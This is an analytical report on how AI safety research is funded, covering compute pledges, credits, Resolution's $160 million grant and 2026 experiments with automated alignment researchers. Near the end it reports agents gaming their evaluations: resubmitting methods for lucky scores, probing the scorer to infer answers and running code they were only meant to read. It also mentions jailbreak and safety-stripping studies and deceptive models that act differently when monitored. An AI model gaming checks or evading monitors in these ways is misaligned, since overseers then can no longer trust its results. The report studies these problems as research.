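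NVIDIA will pay for the computing through British cloud companies it already works with, using chips in Britain. It hasn't yet settled which companies will supply the compute, how the system will work or the commercial terms, nor has it named a body to choose the projects. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* connects the pledge with Britain's attempt to lead in evaluating AI risks despite having no major AI developer of its own. The government welcomed the pledge, but researchers can't yet plan around a specific number of computing hours.

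The number of hours depends on the price in those commercial terms. At $3 per chip-hour, $50 million buys 16.7 million hours, enough to run about 1,900 chips all year. At $2, it buys 25 million hours, enough for about 2,850 chips. Either amount would be a large addition for university researchers, who would otherwise compete for time on a machine with 5,500 chips.

NVIDIA's commercial interest in Britain is far larger than the gift. In 2025 the company and its partners announced plans to invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with as many as 120,000 NVIDIA chips. Companies will buy more chips if they trust AI agents enough to use them widely, so NVIDIA has a reason to want the safety research to succeed. But it also has a reason to prefer research that makes agents easier to sell over research that might show they are too dangerous to use.

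### Clusters, credits and fellowships

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs a much smaller cluster that is free for approved researchers but has a much stricter rule about its use. An earlier version of CAIS's *Compute Cluster* described 256 A100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2020. The cluster now has 80. Running all year, they supply about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of what Isambard-AI can supply with newer chips.

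CAIS staff must approve every project in advance, and each must focus on the safety of machine-learning systems. Research that improves general capabilities is excluded, as is research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. CAIS can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for other work. To keep access, project leaders must report progress three times a year, after the deadlines of major conferences. Full project members have no fixed limit on chip-hours, but the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips, and a single job normally has to finish within 48 hours.

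These rules target the subsidy at safety far more precisely than general access does, but they take staff time and exclude projects whose effects are hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and more useful. CAIS has further restricted access by accepting new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This saves CAIS some selection work, but it excludes good groups that don't have such a grant.

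Even a modest cluster can support influential work. In 2023, researchers using CAIS compute found a way to automatically bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another group showed that year that a few hundred dollars of retraining could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Access to chips matters as well as access to models, because work like the Llama 2 study requires changing the model itself, which an ordinary chatbot subscription doesn't allow.

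Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 of credit for Tinker, its service for retraining open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). This support falls between hardware and model credits, because the researcher controls the training while the company runs the chips. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining, filters that remove hazardous material from training data, and ways to detect a model that earns high scores without doing the intended task. Applicants can also propose other safety projects.

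If the $50,000 were ordinary model credit, it would cover 83 working days for OpenAI's median researcher, at $600 a day, but only about a week for one of the company's heavy users. A grant of this size can pay for one well-defined study, but not for an outside group to use agents as much as the most intensive users inside a laboratory do.

OpenAI and Anthropic combine compute with funding for people. The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to the company's models. Anthropic's fellows receive funding, mentoring and compute, and typically publish their research, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. The article gives no dollar value for the compute in either programme, so it is hard to compare with the Tinker grants. A fellowship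 has an advantage over credits alone because it also pays for somebody to direct the agents and check their results. Britain's Alignment Project likewise offers cloud credits alongside its research grants.

### What a credit is really worth

The face value of a credit is usually based on the supplier's list price, which can be much higher than the supplier's own cost. Once a company has built a data centre and trained a model, the marginal cost of serving one more request is mainly electricity and wear, as long as some chips would otherwise sit idle.

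If a company's chips are busy and it turns away a paying customer to serve a grant recipient, the gift costs it roughly the market price. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, claimed in late 2025 that "the clouds are sold out" and that its installed chips were fully in use, according to FedScoop. If that is right, donated compute was expensive to give at the time. A supplier can reduce the cost by offering researchers off-peak hours.

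NVIDIA's deals with cloud companies make its own cost especially hard to judge. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia expands cloud capacity with CoreWeave* describes a $6.3 billion deal under which NVIDIA must buy any capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud provider, fails to sell through 2032. If NVIDIA gave some of that unsold capacity to British researchers, it would cost almost nothing extra, because NVIDIA would owe CoreWeave the money anyway. CoreWeave is one of NVIDIA's partners in its British data-centre plans, but NVIDIA hasn't chosen the suppliers for the safety pledge. It may equally pay the suppliers $50 million a year in cash.

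A credit is worth less to a researcher than the same amount of cash. It may expire before the project needs it, or pay for usage the group wouldn't have bought at full price. It also works with only one supplier, and moving a project there takes time. A group that builds its experiments around that supplier's tools must spend time moving again when the credit runs out. NVIDIA's pledge includes research using its own OpenShell and Sentry products, which are meant to keep AI agents secure. They may be good tools, but a group that relies on them will find it harder to switch suppliers.

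Suppose a company gives a safety group model credits worth $50,000 at list price, and the group uses $40,000 of them before the rest expire. Of the credits used, $15,000 replaces tokens the group would otherwise have bought from a rival, so the company giving the credits loses no sales. The other $25,000 pays for extra usage.

The $15,000 is worth the same as cash. The extra usage is worth less than its list price, because the group had chosen not to buy it at that price. If its value falls evenly from the list price for the most useful experiment to zero for the least useful, the extra usage is worth half its list price, or $12,500. Adapting the group's software to the company's system takes $3,500 of staff time. The company's marginal cost is assumed to be 30% of the list price.

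| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Face value of the credit | $50,000 |
| Extra usage at list price | $25,000 |
| Gain to the group ($15,000 + $12,500 − $3,500) | $24,000 |
| Cost to the company if its chips were idle | $12,000 |
| Cost to the company if it turned away paying customers | $40,000 |

If the company has idle chips, the $50,000 credit is efficient because it costs the company $12,000 and benefits the group by $24,000. If the chips are busy, the credit is wasteful because the company gives up $40,000 to provide the same benefit. Additionality is 50% of face value in both cases, since the credit leads to $25,000 of extra usage.

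A foundation that bought this credit from the company at full price would spend $50,000 to give the group something worth $24,000, and the company would keep the payment for the unused part. The foundation could avoid the loss from expiry by paying the group's bills as they arrive, and much of the cost of switching by letting the group choose its supplier. Cash would be more flexible still, but a group can spend it on anything, so a funder that specifically wants more agent time may accept some waste to get it.

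NVIDIA's promised $50 million a year is therefore not directly comparable with $50 million in cash grants. It could cost NVIDIA much less, and researchers might value it at less too. To judge the pledge, researchers need to know the price per chip-hour, whether unused hours carry over to the next year, and whether they can choose the supplier.

### When the supplier also makes the model under study

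Safety researchers often examine the products of companies that fund them. A company may choose projects unlikely to embarrass it. Even if it chooses fairly, a researcher who hopes for another grant or a job has a reason to soften a damaging conclusion. Campus Technology notes that AI companies use pay and compute to compete for a small pool of safety researchers, so many fellows can realistically hope for a job.

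The supplier also controls access, and can withdraw the credit or replace the model halfway through a study. If a researcher tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack, the supplier's automatic systems may wrongly flag the test as misuse and block the account. Even a supplier acting in good faith therefore has power over research that might reflect badly on it.

Refusing all company support wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers can't study a closed model without using it, and a company can give them earlier or deeper access than anyone can buy. Thinking Machines Lab's list of topics is also some evidence against the most cynical view. The company invites researchers to study how much harm a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model. It had recently released two such models, so bad results could damage its reputation.

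Because those models are open, other groups can repeat the experiments on different computers, which is a strong safeguard because the company can't stop them by withdrawing its credits. Studies of closed models have less protection. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, depended on the company's data and was published with the company's redactions.

It also helps to have someone other than the donor choose the projects. NAIRR does this to some extent, because companies contribute resources to a programme that a public agency leads. Its more than 25 private partners make researchers less dependent on any single company. Britain could do something similar with NVIDIA's compute by letting a research council or the AI Security Institute choose the projects. But an independent committee can't stop a company from changing or withdrawing its model.

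Disclosing the funding is an easier but weaker safeguard. CAIS asks the researchers it supports to acknowledge its compute cluster in their papers and to state that their opinions are not necessarily those of the sponsors. Readers can then take the funding into account, but the researchers' incentives stay the same. A grant agreement can go further if it guarantees the right to publish, limits redactions to specific security risks, keeps the same model version available until the study ends, and gives written permission for tests that would otherwise break the company's rules.

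Protecting a researcher's right to publish doesn't give the findings any influence. Fellows typically have no authority over whether a company releases a model. When OpenAI announced the programme, it hadn't explained how it would use its fellows' results in product decisions.

A foundation can make researchers more independent by paying for ordinary access, so that they owe the company nothing. In the worked example, it would pay $40,000 for the usage that cost the company $12,000 to provide with idle chips. But ordinary customers get only the public version of a model, with the company's safeguards on, so researchers who need an unreleased model or one without those safeguards still need the company's consent.

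## Grants for AI-assisted alignment research

Unlike model credits, a grant can pay for the people who supervise AI agents as well as the agents. In July 2026, Resolution, a new nonprofit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for alignment research that relies heavily on AI labor. Alignment research is the part of safety research that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most other grants in the field are far smaller, and few funders ask for the research to be automated.

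### What makes a grant one for automation

In a grant for automated alignment research, model usage is one of the main budget items, and the plan relies on AI systems to do a large part of the reasoning, coding or experiments. The use of AI tools alone doesn't distinguish these grants, because many safety researchers now use coding agents.

The budget condition isn't enough by itself. A researcher who used $600 of tokens a day, the median at OpenAI, would spend about $138,000 over 230 working days. That would be a large item in most academic budgets, even if the agents only tidied up the code for a conventional study. A group might also spend most of its grant testing when a chatbot deceives people, but it would then be studying the model rather than using it to help do the research.

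Without AI agents, a conventional study would take longer, but a plan for automated research would fail because it assumes more proofs and experiments than the staff could produce. This distinction may become less clear over time. Coefficient already encourages its grantees to plan larger compute budgets, so some ordinary grants could become grants for automation when they are renewed.

### Resolution's $160 million

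Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Its founders came from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist. It planned to raise $100–150 million at first and to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years. By August it had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a blog post that carried one of its job advertisements.

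Coefficient's grant to Resolution is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160m commitment* (2026) points out. It took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution announced the money only a month after launching, so Coefficient was judging people and a plan rather than results.

The plan depends mainly on experienced researchers, tokens for what Resolution calls "semiautomated reasoning", and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It rules out large training runs. The grant clearly meets the condition about the plan and probably meets the one about the budget, but Resolution hasn't broken down its spending.

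How long the money lasts will depend heavily on how much the staff use agents. Suppose Resolution has 60 staff who cost $500,000 a year each, or $30 million in total. If each used $600 of tokens a day, tokens would add about $8 million a year, or 22% of the combined bill. At $7,000 a day, the 90th percentile at OpenAI, tokens would cost $97 million, or 76%. The full $160 million would last about four years at the lower rate and fifteen months at the higher one, excluding any spending on chips.

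Coefficient has unconditionally committed $108 million to Resolution as base funding, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and shared infrastructure for the field. It will pay the remaining $52 million only if Resolution meets conditions based on a combination of its success in hiring and its need for compute, though Resolution's announcement gives no thresholds.

Tying money to hiring and compute helps Coefficient avoid paying for tokens when nobody has time to direct the AI's work. But an organisation can hire quickly by lowering its standards, and it can always find a use for more tokens, so it can meet both conditions without making any research progress.

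If Coefficient had tied the tranche to results instead, Resolution would have stood to lose $52 million if its methods failed, which would have given it a strong reason to keep believing in them. That would have worked against Resolution's aim of finding out whether alignment is hard as well as how to achieve it. Its job advertisement even mentions "celebrating negative research results". Push funding avoids this pressure by paying for inputs.

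### The case for automating theory now

Resolution's argument for spending so much so soon begins with the claim that the best models can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress". Resolution notes that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, which makes automated experiments feasible. It also notes that models have begun to do research mathematics, and that one recent result disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

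The Erdős result is good evidence that models can solve hard problems, but somebody had already stated that problem precisely. Alignment has few problems stated that precisely, and researchers still disagree about what a safe system would provably do. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and accepts that current models have much less of the judgment this requires than the best human researchers.

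Resolution therefore expects its work to look more like ordinary programming with agents than like the Erdős success. Researchers and agents would take turns building up a large body of theory and code, and models from one company would check the work of models from another. Much of the early effort would go into prompts, software tests and other mundane tools. This is a weaker and more believable claim than full automation, but it also means progress will depend on how many good researchers Resolution can hire.

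Resolution also claims that theory makes automated research easier to check, and says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". An AI system can produce experiments that look like progress because a score went up, even though the method will fail on a more capable model. A theory predicts when a method should work, so researchers can test the prediction with an experiment and discard ideas that fail in theory or in experiment.

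Suppose agents produce 1,000 promising ideas, of which 50 are real advances. An experimental check passes 90% of the real advances and 10% of the rest, so 45 of the 140 ideas that pass are real advances (32%). If a theoretical check is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 40 of the roughly 50 ideas that pass both checks are real advances (81%), which leaves human experts far fewer false leads to examine.

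A second check adds less if it has the same flaws as the first. If a theory and an experiment both assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects monitoring, a deceptive model could pass both. Even a correct proof doesn't show that its assumptions hold for a real neural network.

Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees for training methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. Such a guarantee would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level once training time and data are large enough. A serious limitation is that "large enough" could be far more than any developer can afford. Resolution doesn't expect to prove such results for neural networks themselves. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then run experiments to bring actual training closer to those assumptions.

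Resolution describes its theories and proofs as "toy" and doesn't consider even a formal proof a reason to stop testing. It also warns that mistakes are very hard to catch when research depends on taste, and cites Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* on this danger. Theory probably improves checks on automated work, but it can't make them automatic.

The argument's last step is that, with enough money and compute, rigorous research can catch up with the companies building more capable systems. Judging by spending alone, this looks implausible. Even if Resolution spent the whole $160 million in one year, that would be less than 1% of the roughly $19 billion that Anthropic may spend on research compute in 2026. The companies also use the same kinds of agents, so better agents speed up their work too.

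Unequal access to models could widen the gap. Developers now sometimes keep their best models from the public for long periods, and they may refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks strong security. Resolution could end up automating its research with models months older than those the developers use internally. It hopes that a large organisation can afford the security needed to get access, but the developers will still decide whether to grant it.

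Resolution's strategy can still be useful even if it spends less than the companies. It argues that most safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, so a theory group can add ideas they aren't pursuing. One successful idea might improve how every developer trains its models, but developers would have to adopt it. Resolution acknowledges that no existing theory nonprofit has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale.

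Resolution would also find it useful to produce convincing evidence that alignment is harder than developers assume. It is staying outside the laboratories partly because "we might need to yell". Finding such evidence requires less catching up, because a group can expose a flaw in a method without building a better one. Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't secretly working against their users. The grant is a reasonable bet if Coefficient shares that view, but a $160 million commitment isn't evidence that automation works.

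### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project spreads a smaller sum over many researchers. The UK government announced the fund, with more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its backers included Canadian and British public bodies, philanthropic funders, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Private investors could also put money into companies working on alignment.

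By 20 February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole fund.

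OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fifth of the total and enough for about twelve average projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that laboratories are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. This division is convenient for OpenAI because it leaves outsiders with the work that needs the least access to its models, but it also fits the Alignment Project's emphasis on theory well.

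Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which staff judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them, before a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the revised proposals. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria.

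UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It funded about 7% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. Under the original timetable, the first screening would take one week and applicants would receive decisions in November, eight to ten weeks after the September deadline. The government announced the awards in February, though successful applicants may have heard earlier.

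This process probably made OpenAI's late contribution more useful. OpenAI says its money didn't influence the selection and went to projects that reviewers had already vetted. UK AISI already had 101 developed proposals, so it could spend the extra money without running another competition or lowering its standards much. OpenAI was also only one of many funders, which limited its power over individual projects.

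The payment terms are less suitable for automated research. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. If one person in a group used $7,000 of tokens a day, the group would spend $140,000 over a month of 20 working days before the first payment arrived. A university could cover that cost, but a new nonprofit might not be able to. UK AISI can pay in advance in exceptional cases, and model or cloud credits reduce the problem for grantees who receive them.

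Automation doesn't seem to be a main purpose of the fund. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites work on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and on how to build systems that don't try. It organises its questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental. UK AISI deliberately chose areas for its published agenda that it thought the safety community underrated.

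UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects in its announcement, and none of them is mainly a plan to automate alignment research. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The system might eventually help automated researchers, but the project's stated aim is a safer kind of AI. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable.

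The announcement doesn't give the share of projects that involve automation, and three examples are too few to establish it. Many of the other grantees may use agents heavily. But if the £5 million of cloud credits were divided equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. That is enough for many experiments on small models, but not for the kind of agent use Resolution is planning.

The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and UK AISI's website repeated that in March. By August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

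UK AISI gave no reason on the page. Resolution had recruited Irving and other members of the team that ran the fund, which may have been a factor. If so, creating Resolution helped delay the public programme, an effect that the $160 million from Coefficient doesn't measure. But the government might have changed its plans anyway.

### Other calls for proposals

Coefficient paid little attention to automated research a year before it funded Resolution. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical safety research, none of which was automated alignment research. The closest was a category for new ways to align superintelligence, where the funder warned of "a high bar". Applicants could still ask for money to use models, and the funder expected to decide faster on some of those requests.

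The call offered $50,000 to $5 million per grant and began with a 300-word expression of interest. This short first step made it easy for newcomers to apply, but Open Philanthropy was still waiting for researchers to propose projects. By December 2025, Coefficient Giving had concluded that this wasn't enough. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explained that funders weren't receiving promising applications for most of the work they wanted.

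Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, tries to fill those gaps by finding people to start new organisations. It pays for referrals and employs talent scouts. Founders can get $200,000–$2 million to test an idea, then $2–20 million to launch, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to expand. If the work is going well, they can apply for the next stage after as little as three months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

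These stages resemble Resolution's conditional tranche, but Coefficient makes a new decision each time instead of setting conditions in advance. Coefficient can therefore respond more freely to research results, but founders have less certainty. Tailwind covers catastrophic risks from AI, so a founder could use it for automated research or for other work on those risks. Coefficient automatically rejects applications that its systems identify as written by AI.

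Schmidt Sciences runs more conventional research calls. Its 2026 interpretability call offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and change deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The university also reports a $500,000 award to three of its faculty for AI safety and a $92,364 award to a fourth. Such projects need models to study, but the call did not require grantees to automate their research.

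The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, gives priority in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* to "AI-first" projects, which rely mainly on AI to make progress. It asks applicants to spend money on compute that automates their work rather than on large teams. Selected projects can get grants, computing and office space at centres in San Francisco or Berlin.

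Most of these Foresight grants are $30,000 to $100,000. The call closed on 31 October 2026, and Foresight allows about three months for review, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027. Reducing existential risk from AI is one of the call's criteria, but the call also covers nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation and the preservation of bodies. A grant for automated nanotechnology would meet the automation condition but wouldn't fund alignment research.

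Foresight Institute runs a separate programme for AI security and safety, the *Secure AI Grant*, which awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to just over $300,000. Foresight aims to decide on applications within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline.

### One large organisation or many small projects

The case for a large organisation is strongest when the research uses a lot of AI labor. The table shows how many working days of heavy agent use, at $7,000 per person per day, each programme's largest standard award could buy if spent on nothing else.

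| Programme | Size of award | Place of automation | Days of heavy agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Central to the plan | about 22,900 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $50,000–$5 million | Optional | about 710 |
| Project Tailwind, testing an idea | $200,000–$2 million | Optional | about 290 |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Optional | about 190 |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000–$1 million | Not the subject | about 140 |
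| Foresight's nodes | $30,000–$100,000 | Priority | about 14 |

Foresight emphasizes automation, but its grants are too small to cover one person's heavy use of agents for a month. Grantees can still automate narrow tasks with cheaper models or with the computing that Foresight provides. A project that needs thousands of long agent runs would have to find a bigger funder.

A large organisation also spreads fixed costs over more people. Suppose the security that a developer demands before sharing an unreleased model costs $3 million a year. One organisation with 60 staff would pay $50,000 per person, while ten groups of six, each with its own security, would pay $500,000 per person. Software that checks agents' work is also a fixed cost, although groups can share it more easily than secure offices and computers.

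Another reason, according to Resolution, is that different lines of research can help each other. A theory of how networks learn might show when to intervene in training, and research on oversight might show which intervention to use. Colleagues in one building can exchange ideas every day, but separate groups that do so every six months would get only six rounds if superintelligence arrives in three years.

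Large grants also save Coefficient's scarce staff time. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, $160 million would fund about 265 projects, and staff would have to assess and monitor each one.

Small grants reach people a large organisation would miss. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits it may draw experienced people away from groups that would train them. It also thinks new ideas become more valuable as automation improves, because agents can develop an idea quickly once someone has it. Young researchers with unusual ideas may therefore be worth more in a highly automated field, which is a good argument for keeping small grants alongside the large one.

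Small grants can also be fast. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Manifund as able to make grants in days, with each grantmaker deciding independently. A researcher who needs $20,000 of tokens to follow up a surprising result may gain more from a quick grant of that size than from a larger one several months later.

Funding many separate projects also makes it less likely that they will all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder backs ten approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But suppose all ten rely on the same automated research system, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each approach still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 33%.

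Ten independent groups would share some of that risk, because they would probably use the same few companies' models. Resolution also tries to preserve variety by giving its research directors substantial freedom over topics and hiring. But the directors all report to Irving, and a mistake in the organisation's management could affect every team.

Funding both a large organisation and small grants looks better than funding only one. A large organisation can build the tools and security that automation needs, while small grants can test ideas that its directors would reject. Resolution could connect the two through its regranting budget, and it hopes to share its automation tools with other groups. However, a small group that depends on Resolution for money or tools will find it harder to criticise its approach.

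### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder. Its $160 million is about a sixth of the roughly $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. That money and the recent awards to Redwood and Epoch total almost $300 million. If Coefficient's grantmakers have misjudged which research matters, much of the field will prioritise the wrong work.

Coefficient in turn depends mainly on one couple's fortune. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put Dustin Moskovitz's wealth at a little over a quarter of the $37.8 billion that Anthropic's founders had then pledged, or around $10 billion. Without investment gains, giving more than $1 billion a year to AI safety would use that up in less than ten years, even if he gave nothing to other causes. Transformer, which reports on AI and its funders, discloses that Coefficient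 is its main funder, so some of the outside scrutiny depends on the same source.

A fall in the value of AI companies could reduce this funding sooner. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. He asked several people who know the field how likely the leading laboratories were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was probably above 10%. A crash that large could make it harder for Coefficient to pay the conditional $52 million or renew the grant after Resolution had hired the staff it was supposed to hire.

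Resolution hopes to raise much larger sums from several sources once it can show its approach works. New donors from Anthropic are an obvious possibility. Besides the founders' personal pledges, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If that means 5% of the whole company, the pledge was worth about $75 billion when trading began. But money from Anthropic's shareholders would make Resolution somewhat less dependent on Coefficient and more dependent on people whose wealth comes from a company it may need to criticise.

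## What money buys when AI systems do the research

Coefficient's grant to Resolution is a bet that AI labor can produce good alignment research. Whether the bet succeeds depends on the yield, the number of sound safety results produced by each extra dollar spent on AI labor. The yield can start high and then drop as well-chosen problems and people to check the agents' answers run short. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before the yield falls sharply.

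The first figures on what money buys when AI systems do the research come from experiments in 2026. AI agents improved safety cheaply when a computer could score each attempt, but they did badly on open questions that experts had to judge.

### Problems a computer can score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented the work as a test of whether models can speed up alignment research. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

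Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model usage, or $22 an hour. At an assumed $150 an hour for eight-hour days, the two researchers' week would have cost $16,800. The agents achieved a much better score for about the same money, although the researchers were tuning existing methods rather than looking for new ones.

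The agents' methods were less useful outside the original test. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another promising one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but the $18,000 had not yet bought a proven improvement to a commercial model.

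Other work has aimed to fix specific faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduces measurable safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the idea on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into obeying harmful requests).

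For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program then scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see one another's results and build on them for up to 48 hours.

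The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of those attempts were included in the reported results.

Model usage cost about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. About 150 half-hour training runs would add $225 at $3 per chip-hour. A complete search therefore costs roughly $1,200 per failure, excluding the scoring runs and the staff time spent building and checking the benchmarks.

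Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. They paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $1,200 per idea. At about four ideas per failure, the human work cost up to $5,100 per failure. The agents cost less than 3% as much per hour as the researchers, but they worked so many more hours that their search cost about a quarter as much as the human work.

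The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic's researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. That was a severe handicap, since a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

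Picking the best of about 150 attempts also inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points above the average. Testing on the unseen benchmark is a useful check on this, but the results are stronger evidence that the methods work than that agents outperform people.

The most commercially relevant test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples. But the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working to fix, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after further training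 on other tasks.

### Questions that need an expert's judgment

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research that has no automatic score. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits per question and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

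The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and reviewed the literature. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests, then spent days refining unconvincing negative results.

More money would probably not have helped. One agent used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its full $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way. The original agents' papers each cost between $1,000 and $1,200 in model usage and were rejected. A complete search in the study by Chen and colleagues cost about the same and produced a tested improvement.

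Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. Still, bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, because the reviewers cited problems as basic as poor data and unsupported conclusions.

### Why the score matters so much

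An automatic score lets an agent try 150 ideas and keep the best without asking anybody. Most of the ideas can be bad, because each costs only a few dollars to try. If an expert has to read each result, bad ideas also take up the expert's time. For the same reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with the parts of model development that are easy to verify.

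People still have to design how the agents' work is scored. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Others ran programs they were supposed to judge only by reading. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

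Expert ideas may matter less on well-defined problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different broad direction sped up the search, but a rough list of directions is much cheaper than a developed proposal. On well-defined problems, a funder may therefore get more from paying experts to build benchmarks than to suggest solutions.

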